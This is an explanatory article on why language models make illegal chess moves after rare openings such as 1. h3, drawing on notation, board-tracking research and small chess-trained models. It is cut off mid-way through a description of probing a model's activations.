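# Why language models make illegal moves in chess after rare openings such as 1. h3

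## How a language model plays chess from text

A language model is a computer program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given passage. Developers train such models on very large collections of writing, which include a great many chess games because players have written down their games for centuries. A model can therefore play chess without containing a chess program. The user supplies the moves so far, and the model continues the record. Some of its moves are illegal. One example is answering the rare first move 1. h3 with Bh5, a reply that is common after h3 later in a game but impossible on move one. Since about 2020, researchers have used errors like this to study whether a model has learned the rules of chess or has only memorised which moves tend to follow others.

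An illegal move here means one that the rules forbid in the current position. Giving away the queen for nothing is bad but legal. Unreadable answers, which contain no recognisable move, are a different fault, though published counts often combine them with illegal moves.

### Three notations

Players usually store games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a text format with a header for the names, date and result, followed by numbered moves. The moves themselves are in standard algebraic notation (SAN). One numbered move covers a turn by each side, and a turn by one side alone is a ply. Chess software often uses UCI notation instead, named after the Universal Chess Interface. A third format, Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), describes a single position and leaves out the moves that led to it. Here are the first five plies of a common opening, the Ruy Lopez, in all three:

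| Format | Text |
|---|---|
| PGN, with moves in SAN | 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 |
| UCI | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 |
| FEN (position after 3. Bb5) | r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3 |

A FEN describes the board from Black's back rank down to White's, using capital letters for White's pieces and digits for consecutive empty squares. It then lists the side to move, the remaining castling rights, any en passant square and two move counters.

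SAN is the notation that matters most for illegal moves. The format's specification, *PGN-Standard*, has the writer give the piece's letter, omitted for pawns, and the square it lands on. The writer leaves out the start square unless two pieces of the same kind could both make the move. "Bb5" therefore doesn't show where the bishop came from, and a reader must already know where the bishops stand and what blocks them to judge whether the move is legal. A reader also needs to know the board to judge "f1b5", but the start square is written out, so a wrong one is visible in the text.

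Correct SAN also depends on whether another piece of the same type can legally move to the same square, so the text of a game contains some information about the position even where it doesn't describe the board. If White has knights on c3 and g1 and both can move to e2, the writer must show which one moves by writing Nce2 or Nge2. But if Black has a bishop on b4, the white king is on e1 and d2 is empty, the c3 knight can't move without exposing the king to check. Only the g1 knight can then move to e2, so the correct notation is Ne2.

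### From text prediction to a move

*Watching a Language Model Learning Chess* (Stöckl, 2021) treats a game as a sentence whose words are the moves. The model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, from all the text before it. In Stöckl's models, a game of fifty moves by each side takes about 200 tokens, or about two for each player's move. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

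A user can get a move from the model by ending the game record where that move would come next. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model released that September, a PGN header with Garry Kasparov as White and Magnus Carlsen as Black, followed by "1. e4". The model continued with e5. If the text ends in "1. h3" instead, the same procedure yields a reply to 1. h3, because PGN normally puts Black's move straight after White's, without its own number. The prompt contains no instruction to play a good move, or even a legal one. The model could also continue with a result marker such as "1-0", since people sometimes abandon online games after one move.

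Two of Carlini's examples show how literally the model continues text. After 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2, a joke opening in which White moves the king out early, the model answered Ke7, which is just as bad. Carlini guesses that people who face this opening tend to copy the joke. In another game, the opponent castled kingside, written O-O. Because the prompt was missing a space at the end, the model continued with "-O", which turned the opponent's move into queenside castling, O-O-O.

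Tests of newer chat models often use other prompts. In the chess matches in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each model receives a FEN and the full PGN and must answer in SAN. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) withholds the past moves but lets the model request a picture of the board and a list of legal moves. Results from these set-ups do not carry over to a prompt that contains only "1. h3", because a model given a FEN does not have to work out the position from the moves, and a model given a list of legal moves only has to copy one.

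### What a legal reply requires

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal et al., 2022) breaks playing chess from text into four parts. The model has to infer whose turn it is, represent where every piece stands, select a piece that can move, and give that piece a legal move. For the second part, called board tracking, a chess program stores the board and updates it after each move, but a model that receives only a list of moves has to work out the position from the whole list.

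Their example shows how an illegal move can indicate what the model got wrong. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6, they supply f1, the square of White's bishop, as the start of the next UCI move. The legal completions are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. A model that produces g1 has probably failed to track which piece is on f1, since bishops can't move sideways. If it produces g2, the direction is right for a bishop, but White's own pawn is on that square.

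Whether a move is legal depends on the position as well as on how the piece moves. Bishops, rooks and queens cannot pass through other pieces. A pinned piece, one that shields its king from attack, may not leave the line of the pin. A player in check must move the king, capture the attacker or block the line. Castling and en passant also depend on earlier moves. Check accounts for many of the illegal moves in some tests. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 on positions with randomly placed pieces. The side to move was in check in 54% of these positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. The in-check positions produced between 57% and 97% of all illegal moves on the random set, depending on the model.

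By this standard, replying legally to 1. h3 is about as easy as chess gets. Black has twenty legal replies, sixteen by pawns and four by knights, and the same twenty are legal after any first move by White. The game database ChessTempo lists 746 replies to 1. h3 from games up to 2024. Black chose 1...d5 in 313 of them and 1...e5 in 220, and never moved a bishop. A model could ignore White's first move and always answer e5 without breaking a rule, so a legal reply to 1. h3 is weak evidence that it knows the rules. A bishop move, which is illegal here, is clear evidence that the position did not determine the reply.

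### How rare 1. h3 is

Most recorded games start with one of a few moves. The *Chess Opening Explorer* of Chessgames.com covers mostly tournament chess. As of August 2025, White opened with 1. e4, 1. d4, 1. Nf3 or 1. c4 in about 98% of its 1,887,152 games, and with 1. h3 in 134, or about one game in 14,000.

Players on the free server Lichess choose unusual first moves more often. A forum post there, *Popularity slope of chess openings*, puts 1. h3 at 0.073% of games in May 2024, or roughly one in 1,400, compared with 58.6% for 1. e4. An undated post, *Popularity of initial moves*, lists 3,313,957 games with 1. h3 out of 4.74 billion, which is also about 0.07%.

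Lichess had published 7.95 billion standard rated games by June 2026, and at the 2024 rate between five and six million of them would start with 1. h3. A model's exposure to the opening depends on how many of those games were in its training set. Stöckl's smallest set had 99,604 Lichess games, of which about 70 would start with 1. h3 at the Lichess rate. Toshniwal and colleagues used at most 200,000 games from a collection of stronger play. At the tournament rate, about 14 of those would start with 1. h3, and their smallest set of 15,000 might include one. For a commercial model, the number is unknown unless the developer discloses the training data.

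Rare sequences are also easy to confuse with rare positions. A rare sequence is an order of moves that seldom or never occurs in the training games. A rare position is an arrangement of pieces that seldom or never occurs there, however the players reached it. The unusual sequence 1. e3 e6 2. e4 e5 leads to the same position as 1. e4 e5, one of the most familiar in chess. Conversely, a long game of sensible moves usually reaches a position that has never occurred before. The opening 1. h3 starts as a rare sequence but can quickly lead to a more common position, since 1. h3 e5 2. e4 gives the same board as 1. e4 e5 2. h3. The order of moves might still affect a model that continues text, though it makes no difference to a player who looks only at the board.

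### Move habits and rules

A move habit is a learned tendency to follow one written move with another, whether or not the position allows it. A model that plays from habits alone doesn't track the board, and relies on many associations between stretches of move text and what usually comes next. A model that plays from rules tracks the board accurately and puts its probability on legal moves. It need not contain the rules in human-readable form, as long as its internal computation gives the same answers. Researchers look for an internal representation of the board with probes, which are small classifiers that read facts, such as which piece is on a given square, from a model's internal activations.

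Both accounts predict legal moves in ordinary openings, where common replies are legal anyway, but their predictions differ as the openings grow stranger. If the model relies on habits, it should make illegal moves more often as the text departs from the training games, and those moves should be ones that are common and legal in some more familiar setting. If it follows rules, a bizarre opening may lead to weaker play, but its moves should remain legal. To test this contrast, Stöckl started games from typical openings, from positions ten moves into unseen human games, and from positions after ten random moves. Typical openings occur so often in training that a model can simply remember what follows, whereas it has very little to remember after random moves.

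A rising error rate after random moves does not by itself show that a model fails to track the board. Random moves tend to leave the king exposed and the pieces scattered, and even a model that tracks the board could make more errors in such positions. Better tests compare different move sequences that reach the same position, or examine which illegal move the model made.

A chess model trained on game records could learn an internal board, since that may be the most effective way to predict those records. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) points out that such models must infer legality from statistical patterns alone, which leaves them prone to illegal moves when the input differs from the training games. That warning is fair, but the training method alone doesn't tell us whether a model has learned an internal board or only habits.

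Language models probably combine board tracking with habit. A model might have most of the board right, be wrong about two or three squares, and rely on habit where it is unsure. One of Stöckl's models, a GPT-2 network trained on move lists in SAN, began a recapture by rook or queen on the file where a capture had just taken place, in a complicated middlegame where no such recapture existed. Recapturing is usually right, and the model's representation of the board was too inaccurate to rule it out. A model's knowledge of the rules can also be incomplete. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) trained a 64-million-parameter chess model without ever using replies to check as training targets. In check, the model put 48% of its probability on moves that followed how the pieces move but ignored the check. Neither pure board tracking nor pure habit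 explains that result. If models combine the two, errors should increase gradually rather than suddenly, and should be most common where a strong habit involves a part of the board the model is unsure about.

### Counting illegal moves

Published figures for illegal moves measure different things, so the same model can have very different rates. If 10% of a model's first attempts are illegal and it makes forty moves in a game, more than 98% of its games will contain an illegal attempt. If it gets four attempts at each move and every attempt is independent, only about 0.4% of its games will end in a loss for illegality. The actual share would probably be higher, because a model with a wrong idea of the board may well repeat its mistake.

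Limits on retries vary widely. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues allow three retries and tell the model only that its move was invalid. *ChessArena* (2025) allows five. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a model loses after ten illegal moves in a row within one turn. The headline figure is the number of illegal moves divided by the number of turns, so a single turn can add up to ten to the count. Kolasani and colleagues allow three attempts at each step of a conversation, and after an illegal move their software sends back the position in FEN, which makes the next attempt easier.

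Some measures also combine illegal moves with answers the software could not interpret. Kolasani and colleagues separate the two and found that, across 76 models, 62.1% of mistakes were uninterpretable responses and 37.9% were illegal moves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues count both as "rethinks", and the "sanity" score in *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) subtracts every answer that is not a valid move, whatever the reason. A poor result on either of these measures may reflect formatting errors more than weak chess.

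Some measures do not rely on complete games. Toshniwal and colleagues supply the start square and check whether the model's top choice of end square is legal, so the model does not have to find a movable piece. Stöckl counts how many correct moves a model produces before its first error. He draws each move at random from the likelier candidates, so a model that gives illegal moves a modest probability can make an error that a top-choice test would miss. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) apply a much stricter standard called soundness, under which a model fails if it can produce even one invalid sequence.

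At the other extreme, *CHSM8* (2026) presents a chess model that scores only the legal moves, which a separate chess library supplies. Its illegal-move rate is therefore always zero, whatever the network has learned. Removing illegal moves from the calculation during training backfired, because the network never learned to suppress them itself.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that retries after errors cluster late in the game for the models they tested, which were leading systems as of February 2026. The average over whole games is therefore a poor guide to how often a model makes an error on its first move.

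## The reply Bh5 to 1. h3

After 1. h3, Black's pieces are all on their starting squares, so only the pawns and knights can move. The pawns on b7 and d7 block the bishop on c8, and the pawns on e7 and g7 block the bishop on f8. The f8 bishop could never reach h5, because it stays on dark squares and h5 is light.

The c8 bishop needs at least two moves to reach h5, first to g4 and then to h5. Black must move the d-pawn before either, so the earliest possible Bh5 is on Black's third move. Even then the route is unattractive, because White's pawn on h3 could capture the bishop on g4. Chessiverse's *Clemenz Opening* (2026), a guide to 1. h3 under its usual name, gives preventing Bg4 as the move's one small justification. The only legal way for Black to occupy h5 immediately is to push the h-pawn two squares, which SAN writes as h5, one letter different from Bh5.

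### Where Bh5 normally follows h3

When "h3 Bh5" occurs in a real game, the bishop is typically already on g4. One example is 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 d6 4. Nc3 Bg4 5. h3 Bh5. Black's fourth move puts the bishop on the same diagonal as White's queen, with the knight on f3 between them. White's fifth move attacks the bishop. Black can then take the knight, retreat towards c8, or stay on the diagonal by moving to h5.

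In this position Bh5 is a mistake, because White can play 6. Nxe5. If Black takes the queen, White gives checkmate with 7. Bxf7+ Ke7 8. Nd5, and otherwise White comes out at least a pawn ahead. But Bh5 is legal here, and in many similar positions it is a good move.

The text "5. h3 Bh5" differs from "1. h3 Bh5" by one character. The proposed explanation is that a model that had learned that Bh5 often follows h3, and gave little weight to the rest of the record, could also write it on move one. No published transcript appears to show a model answering 1. h3 with Bh5, so the example illustrates the explanation but is not evidence for it.

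### A toy calculation

A small calculation shows how frequency alone could produce the error. Its numbers are invented, and it is a picture of the idea, not a description of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Suppose a model estimates the chance of each reply in two ways, once from games that began exactly like this one and once from every place in the training games where the last move occurred. It then takes a weighted average:

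p(reply) = w × p(reply | whole game so far) + (1 − w) × p(reply | last move)

The vertical bar means "given". The weight w is n / (n + 1000), where n is the number of training games that open 1. h3. With no such games, w is zero and the model uses only the estimate based on the last move. With 1,000 games the two estimates count equally, and with many more the last-move estimate has little effect.

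Now let Bh5 follow h3 25% of the time across all games but never on move one. Let e5 follow h3 2% of the time across all games and 30% of the time on move one. If n is 300, then w is 300/1300, or about 0.23. Bh5 gets 0.77 × 25%, which is about 19%. The legal reply e5 gets 0.23 × 30% plus 0.77 × 2%, or about 8%. More games change the result:

| Games that open 1. h3 (n) | Weight w | Bh5 | e5 |
|---|---|---|---|
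| 0 | 0 | 25% | 2% |
| 70 | 0.07 | 23% | 4% |
| 300 | 0.23 | 19% | 8% |
| 767 | 0.43 | 14% | 14% |
| 30,000 | 0.97 | 0.8% | 29% |
| 5,000,000 | 0.9998 | 0.005% | 30% |

Stöckl's smallest training set would contain about 70 such games, and the full Lichess archive at least five million. How often Bh5 appears also depends on how the software picks the move. With 300 such games, a program that took the likelier of these two replies would write Bh5 every time, while one that drew replies at random according to their probabilities would write it about one time in five. With 30,000 games, the first program would never write Bh5, and the second would write it about once in 124 tries.

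One of the invented numbers is close to real play. In the Lichess blitz and rapid games that Chessiverse counts, Black answers 1. h3 with e5 in 30% of games at a rating of 1800 and in 51% at 400.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) provides some evidence for the part of the formula that uses only the last move. It found small parts of transformer language models that predict the next token from the current token alone. But a chess move usually takes more than one token. In a model that processes one character at a time, the last token before Black's reply may be a space. The pattern of writing Bh5 after h3 spans several tokens, so a bigram subnetwork could not produce it without the rest of the model.

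### OpenAI's rating filter

In December 2023, OpenAI stated that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, came only from players with an Elo of 1800 or higher. Elo is the standard rating scale for playing strength, and a rating of 1800 indicates a good club player. This restriction bears on how many games with 1. h3 GPT-4 saw. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes the statement and suggests that it explains why OpenAI's models were then better at chess than other companies'.

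Such a filter would remove most games with 1. h3, because weak players choose it more often than strong ones. Chessiverse counts 3,242,037 blitz and rapid games with the opening on Lichess, of which only 514,436, or 16%, are in rating bands of 1800 and above. At a rating of 400, about one game in 740 starts with 1. h3, compared with one in 3,200 at 2000.

A rating filter would remove a smaller share of games that begin with other odd first moves than of those that begin with 1. h3. According to Chessiverse's *Anderssen's Opening* (2026), 1. a3 is most popular among the strongest players, appearing in about one game in 850 in the 2500 band. A filter at 1800 would keep 28% of 1. a3 games. In these data, 1. a3 is about 1.2 times as common as 1. h3 before filtering and about 2.1 times as common afterwards.

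In the toy calculation, the filter matters only if the training set is fairly small. Cutting 5,000 games with 1. h3 by 84% leaves about 800, and Bh5 rises from 4% to 14%. If the training set held all the Lichess games that Chessiverse counts, the same cut would raise Bh5 from 0.008% to 0.05%, still negligible. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't give the number of games or name the site or federation whose ratings it used, and an 1800 rating on Lichess is not the same as an 1800 rating in tournament chess. The statement also doesn't cover games quoted in ordinary web pages, which may have been in GPT-4's training data too.

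The filter also changes the most common legal reply. Lichess players rated below 1800 most often answer 1. h3 with e5, but those rated 1800 or higher prefer d5. A model that followed the statistics of filtered games should therefore be more likely to play d5.

### What the toy leaves out

A transformer can use every earlier token in the text, including the move number. Black can't legally move a bishop on the first turn, whatever White plays, and a model can learn this from all of its training games, not only those that open 1. h3. The toy model doesn't use that evidence. Suppose it gave half of its last-move weight to a third estimate, based only on the fact that this is Black's first move, and suppose e5 is the reply in 30% of all games. With 300 games that open 1. h3, the probability of Bh5 would then fall from 19% to just under 10%, and the probability of e5 would rise from 8% to 19%.

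GPT-4's training format probably made the move number more prominent. In the sample prompts that OpenAI published in this format, Black's moves have their own numbers, as in "6... Bg4 7. h3 7... Bxf3". The text just before the reply to 1. h3 is therefore "1...", and Bh5 never follows "1..." in a legal game.

In normal games, Bg4 almost always appears before "h3 Bh5", so its absence after 1. h3 is another clue that Bh5 is illegal. A model could avoid the error by learning to write Bh5 only after Bg4, even if it learned nothing about the board or how bishops move.

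The toy model is also inaccurate because it averages, so a habit keeps its share of the average however much other evidence there is against it. A transformer instead adds up scores for each possible token from many parts of the network, then converts the totals to probabilities. Adding to a score multiplies the token's probability relative to the others, so one strongly negative contribution can almost eliminate a move. If the last move alone gave Bh5 a probability of 25%, and the signs that this is move one lowered its score by 5, its probability would fall to about 0.2%.

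It is also unclear whether "the whole game so far" should include the header before the moves. Carlini's 2023 prompt for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had a header that gave the players' ratings as 2900 and 2800. Probably no training game combined that header with 1. h3. If the header counts as part of the game, n is zero and the formula gives Bh5 a probability of 25%. But a transformer can learn that the names and ratings don't affect which moves are legal.

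The toy formula is least accurate later in the game. Once a game has left the training data, n is zero and the formula relies on the last move alone, so illegal moves should be common in every middlegame. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained transformers only on PGN text. In a sample of 100 games, none matched a training game by the tenth turn, yet 99.8% of the larger model's moves were legal. The model must have used something besides remembered games and the last move.

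*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* compared small chess models with a ranking of moves by how often each side plays them, regardless of the position on the board. In positions where a player was in check for the first time and had at least two legal replies, the player chose the highest-ranked legal reply 40.5% of the time. A legal reply picked at random would match the player's choice 29% of the time. Move frequency therefore helps predict which legal reply a player will choose. Because this comparison covers only legal replies, it does not show that frequency could keep a model from making illegal ones.

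### Recorded errors of a similar kind

The idea that a model may play a familiar reply in the wrong position goes back at least to January 2020. In Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, the blogger Scott Alexander plays White against GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that the programmer Shawn Presser had trained on chess games. Alexander improvised his moves, which happened to resemble a standard opening. On move 13 GPT-2 played Qa5, and Alexander took the queen. A commenter, ggreer, pointed out that Qa5 often gives check to a king on e1, but White had already castled and had a queen on e1 instead. The move looks habitual, but it was legal, so the game shows only that habit can lead to a terrible move.

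McShane (2023), in *Bot moves*, describes an illegal move from early 2023. ChatGPT followed a standard line of the Ruy Lopez against the chess engine Stockfish, then tried to castle with its own bishop in the way. Players normally castle early in the Ruy Lopez, so the error fits a habit of castling at about that point. But later in the game ChatGPT added pieces to the board and moved queens over knights, which suggests it had lost track of the position. The castling error could have had the same cause.

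One game on OpenAI's developer forum contains an illegal Bh5. The user typed one move at a time in ordinary sentences, and the model, playing Black, commented on its replies. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nf6, White's knight took the pawn on e5 and went back to f3 when Black's d-pawn attacked it. The model moved its light-squared bishop to g4 and exchanged it for that knight, and White recaptured with the g-pawn. Black then moved the queen to d7, and White pushed the h-pawn to h4. All of these moves were legal, but the model then answered Bh5, even though it had already exchanged its light-squared bishop. The thread's title, *I attempted to play chess with the AI to mixed results*, calls the model only "the AI". A reply in the thread by dresetar (2023) is dated 15 January, so the game was played by then, before the release of GPT-4.

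Black had one bishop left, on f8, and it could move only to e7. The model wrote that Bh5 attacked the pawn on h4, which a bishop on h5 would not do. When the user objected, it gave h6 instead, to defend a nonexistent bishop on h5. It then gave Qf6, although the queen could not reach f6 and Black's own knight was there.

This is the closest recorded case to 1. h3 Bh5, but it only weakly supports the same explanation. White's move was h4, which does not attack a bishop on g4 and so gives it no reason to retreat. A simpler possible explanation is that the model assumed each piece was still on the last square written for it. Black's last bishop move was Bxf3, and a bishop on f3 could legally go to h5, so the model may have missed only that White had recaptured. That shortcut could not produce Bh5 after 1. h3, because no bishop has moved yet.

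### Other possible causes

If a model answered 1. h3 with Bh5, it might have failed to track the board, which is a common cause of errors in long games. In one game in *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT was two queens and a rook ahead on move 33, then tried to capture its own queen. But after 1. h3 only one pawn has moved, so there is very little to track. A model that got this position wrong would probably have no usable picture of the starting board.

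A model that tracks the board poorly might still fall back on move habits, in which case both would contribute to the error. The kind of illegal move can help separate the two causes. Habits should mainly produce bishop moves that often follow h3, such as Bh5 and Bxf3. Poor board tracking should also produce illegal moves unrelated to h3, such as Qh4 or castling.

Chat formatting may also explain the illegal move. Willison reports a November 2024 theory by the blogger Dynomight that models play much worse when the user presents the game as a conversation instead of a plain game record (PGN). A chat model's Bh5 would be stronger evidence that the rare opening caused the error if the same model also played it when continuing a PGN.

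The error could also come from tokenisation, the way software splits text into tokens. Cook (2025), in *Practical consequences of tokenization details*, discusses Dynomight's observation that open models played much worse when the prompt ended with a space after the move number. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it. If the user has already typed the space, the model has to start its move with a token that rarely appears there in its training data. The same could happen with "1. h3" and a trailing space. But this problem should also affect replies to 1. e4, and it doesn't explain why the reply would be Bh5 in particular. Testing both openings with and without the space would show whether it matters.

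### Predictions for other rare moves

The best comparison for 1. h3 is 1. a3. Black has the same twenty legal replies after both, and both records are one ply long. They are also similarly rare, with 3.3 million and 4.5 million games in *Popularity of initial moves*. Later in the game, though, the usual replies to h3 and a3 differ. White often plays a3 to attack a bishop on b4. After 1. d4 Nf6 2. c4 e6 3. Nc3 Bb4 4. a3, for example, Black usually takes the knight with Bxc3+, and in other openings the bishop may retreat to a5.

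If habits cause the errors, illegal replies to 1. h3 should include Bh5 but rarely Ba5 or Bxc3, and the reverse should hold after 1. a3. A trailing space or a chat format might raise the number of errors after both moves, but neither would explain why the illegal bishop move changed with White's pawn move. If the illegal replies were much the same after both openings, that would count against the habit explanation.

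Other first moves allow similar predictions, though the habits behind them may be weaker or stronger:

| Opening | Illegal reply a habit would suggest | Where that reply is normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. b4 | Bxb4 | Black's bishop is on c5 |
| 1. Nh3 | Bxh3 | Black's d-pawn has moved |
| 1. Na3 | Bxa3 | Black's e-pawn has moved |

These openings also differ in frequency. *Popularity of initial moves* lists 20.5 million games with 1. b4, 1.2 million with 1. Nh3 and 0.4 million with 1. Na3. If habits take over because examples are scarce, errors should be most common after 1. Na3 and least common after 1. b4, provided the habits are about equally strong.

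A model could pass all of these tests by learning that Black never starts with a bishop move. White's second move is a harder test because a bishop may already be free to move. In the Ruy Lopez, White usually answers 3...a6 by retreating the bishop from b5 to a4. After the rare opening 1. e4 a6, a model following this habit would play 2. Ba4, which is illegal because the bishop is still on f1. That bishop has other legal moves, so a simple rule against early bishop moves would not be enough to separate legal moves from illegal ones. Similarly, 1. d4 h6 could lead to an illegal 2. Bh4, a normal retreat when the bishop is on g5.

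UCI notation would give more detail about an error than SAN, because the model must also write the square the piece leaves. A model that had copied the usual bishop retreat would answer h2h3 with g4h5, even though g4 is empty. A model that had the bishop on its correct square but got its movement wrong would write c8h5. This test needs a model that has seen many games in UCI notation, because one trained only on SAN could not have learned to write the retreat as g4h5.

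These predictions depend on how often each reply follows each move in the training games. Researchers can count this when they have the training set, which is one advantage of studying small models trained only on chess.

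## Small models trained only on chess games

Researchers who train their own chess model know which games it was trained on. They can also retrain it on fewer games to measure how much the extra games helped, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with GPT-4. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2024. The models are tiny by later standards, with 25 million to just under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their error rates don't apply to a commercial model of late 2026, but the models do show which parts of chess a network can learn from little text and which require much more.

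### Illegal moves by piece

Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020), in *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, wanted to know whether a language model could stand in for a survey of human beliefs, and used chess because they could check the answers. They used a program to rewrite about 23,000 games from the site The Week in Chess in English, with sentences such as "White moves pawn from c2 to c4". They then trained a GPT-2 model on these games. The model had 117 million parameters, and OpenAI had already trained it on web pages. They gave it short prompts such as "In move 20" and checked 156,316 moves in the text it produced, of which 503 (0.32%) were illegal.

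Each passage was 100 characters long, too short to establish a position. The check could therefore cover only how each piece moves, such as whether a bishop stayed on a diagonal, and a model could pass it without tracking the board.

Feldman and Bucchiarone also trained models on smaller parts of the text. At about 36 lines per game, 50,000 lines is roughly 1,400 games.

| Piece | Illegal, 800,000 lines | 200,000 lines | 50,000 lines |
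|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.03% | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| King | 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.38% |
| Rook | 0.13% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Knight | 0.15% | 2.30% | 29.01% |
| Bishop | 0.35% | 8.86% | 63.13% |
| Queen | 2.04% | 20.29% | 38.13% |

People move rooks and bishops about equally often, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap between them. Feldman and Bucchiarone suggest that the bishop's pattern is harder to learn. A rook always keeps either the letter or the number of its starting square, while a bishop changes both by the same amount. The smallest model broke the diagonal rule 63% of the time, and choosing squares at random would break it about 86% of the time, so the model had learned only a little of the rule.

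Every model moved each kind of piece about as often as people do. The smallest model made a realistic number of bishop moves, but most of them were illegal, which suggests that models need less text to learn how often each piece moves than to learn the rules for moving it. Moving the c8 bishop to h5 after 1. h3 would be an error of this kind, because h5 is not on a diagonal from c8. Such errors were common in the smallest model and rare in the largest.

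### Legality with up to 200,000 games

Toshniwal and colleagues tested whether a language model can track the board. They trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture from random weights, using only chess games. The games were in UCI notation, with each square as one token, so the researchers could end a prompt with the square a piece was on and test whether the model predicted a square that piece could move to.

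UCI notation leaves out piece letters, so the right letter was inserted before a random 15% to 25% of the moves in training. The model could then be tested on where a piece is, using a prompt that ends with a letter such as "N". A correct answer names the square of a knight that can move.

The test used 1,000 unfinished games, each 51 to 100 plies long. No training game contained the full move sequence of any of them. Each game came with two questions, one about the piece the player moved next and one about another piece that could legally move.

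| Training games | Finds the piece moved next | Legal destination, piece moved next | Legal destination, another piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3% | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 98.2% | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 91.9% |

With 200,000 training games, the model trained with piece letters could locate the pieces almost perfectly, while the plain UCI model still chose some illegal destinations. The UCI model made more of these errors when prompted to move a piece other than the one the player moved next. Players usually choose a piece that has a sensible move, and the model can often find that move by following common patterns in the games. Those patterns help less with the other pieces, some of which have only pointless moves. The king also explains part of the difference. It was the subject of a third of the prompts about other pieces, compared with 13% of the prompts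 about the piece moved next, and it has more ways to move illegally because it can't move into check.

*Learning Chess Blindfolded* (2021), a longer version of the study by Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, sorts the errors by type. When predicting where the next piece would move, models trained on 15,000 games chose a square that such a piece could never reach in 168 of 1,000 prompts. This fell to 16 with 50,000 games and 1 with 200,000. Moves through another piece fell more slowly, from 48 to 30 to 10, as did moves that left the king in check, from 40 to 25 to 12. To avoid these last two errors, a model must combine the locations of several pieces. One explanation Toshniwal and colleagues offer is that the model had "mimicked" legal play in such cases without learning a general procedure.

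The model trained on 200,000 games had particular trouble with check. When the king was in check and the prompt specified a different piece to move, the model left the king in check in 7 of 26 cases, even though a player had found a legal move with that piece. It made no such error in the 835 cases where the king was not in check and the prompt specified a piece other than the king.

The prompt always names a piece that can move, so this test can't detect whether a model would try to move a bishop from g4 when g4 is empty.

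### The need for the whole game

A game record lists only changes to the board. A piece that last moved forty plies ago appears only far back in the text, and a piece that hasn't moved, such as the c8 bishop after 1. h3, doesn't appear at all. To test how much the older text matters, Toshniwal and colleagues restricted the model to the most recent 50 tokens, or about 25 plies. With 50,000 training games, the share of predicted destination squares that were legal fell from 92.9% to 86.0%.

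With 200,000 games, the figure fell from 97.7% to 95.8%, but the published row for that model is identical to the row for a different network, so one of them may be a copying error. A small fall would make sense because each layer of the network can pass on information from a little further back, which lets older moves still influence the answer.

They also tried an LSTM, an older kind of network that keeps a running summary of the text but can't look back at the text itself. It did worse than the full transformer at every data size, scoring 93.4% when trained on 200,000 games. They concluded that a model needs access to the whole game to perform well.

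Later work limits that conclusion to the networks originally tested. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to output the complete position after every ply. Newer designs that also keep a running summary clearly outperformed a transformer at about 3 million and 8 million parameters. A good enough summary can evidently replace the full record, at least in small networks trained with the correct board as a target.

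### Stöckl's tests with up to two million games

Stöckl (2021) had his models write the rest of the game, so they had to choose the piece as well as its destination. He started from OpenAI's web-trained versions of GPT-2, in three sizes, and trained them on 99,604, 577,202 and 2,163,417 Lichess games. The web-trained versions could not play chess. The small one continued "e4 d5" with "e5 e8 8 f8)", and the largest did no better. Nearly all of the finished models' chess ability must therefore have come from the Lichess games.

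Models trained on more games made longer runs of correct moves, whether they started from typical openings, unseen human games or ten random moves. Model size made little difference. After random moves, even the better models averaged only a few correct moves before their first error.

The usual measures of a language model ranked these models in the opposite order from their legal play. The models trained on the fewest games improved fastest at predicting the next move, but made illegal moves soonest when they generated their own games. This would be consistent with the models memorising particular games, though Stöckl doesn't test for that. A good prediction score is therefore poor evidence that a model will play legally.

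Stöckl removed move numbers and all games of fewer than 20 moves from his data. In his format, "h3 Bh5" looks the same at any stage of a game, so only the preceding text can show that a game has just begun. A start marker could make this clearer. In *Language Models Explore the Linguistics of Chess*, Schmid, Maag and colleagues trained GPT-2 on up to a million games and found that adding a start marker reduced errors. Larger training sets also helped, and their best model averaged up to 50 correct moves per game, counting both sides.

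### Reading the board from a model's activations

These tests all infer the model's representation of the board from its moves. Adam Karvonen tried to read that representation directly, using a model called Chess-GPT. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* describes how he trained two networks, one with 8 layers and one with 16, from random weights on 16 million Lichess games. At the Lichess rate, about 11,000 of those games would start with 1. h3. The networks were trained to predict the next character of ordinary PGN text, without ever being given a picture of the board or a statement of the rules.

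Karvonen's probes read the board in four steps:

1. Run the model on a game record up to the point where a move comes next. Each layer then outputs a list of 512 numbers, its activations.
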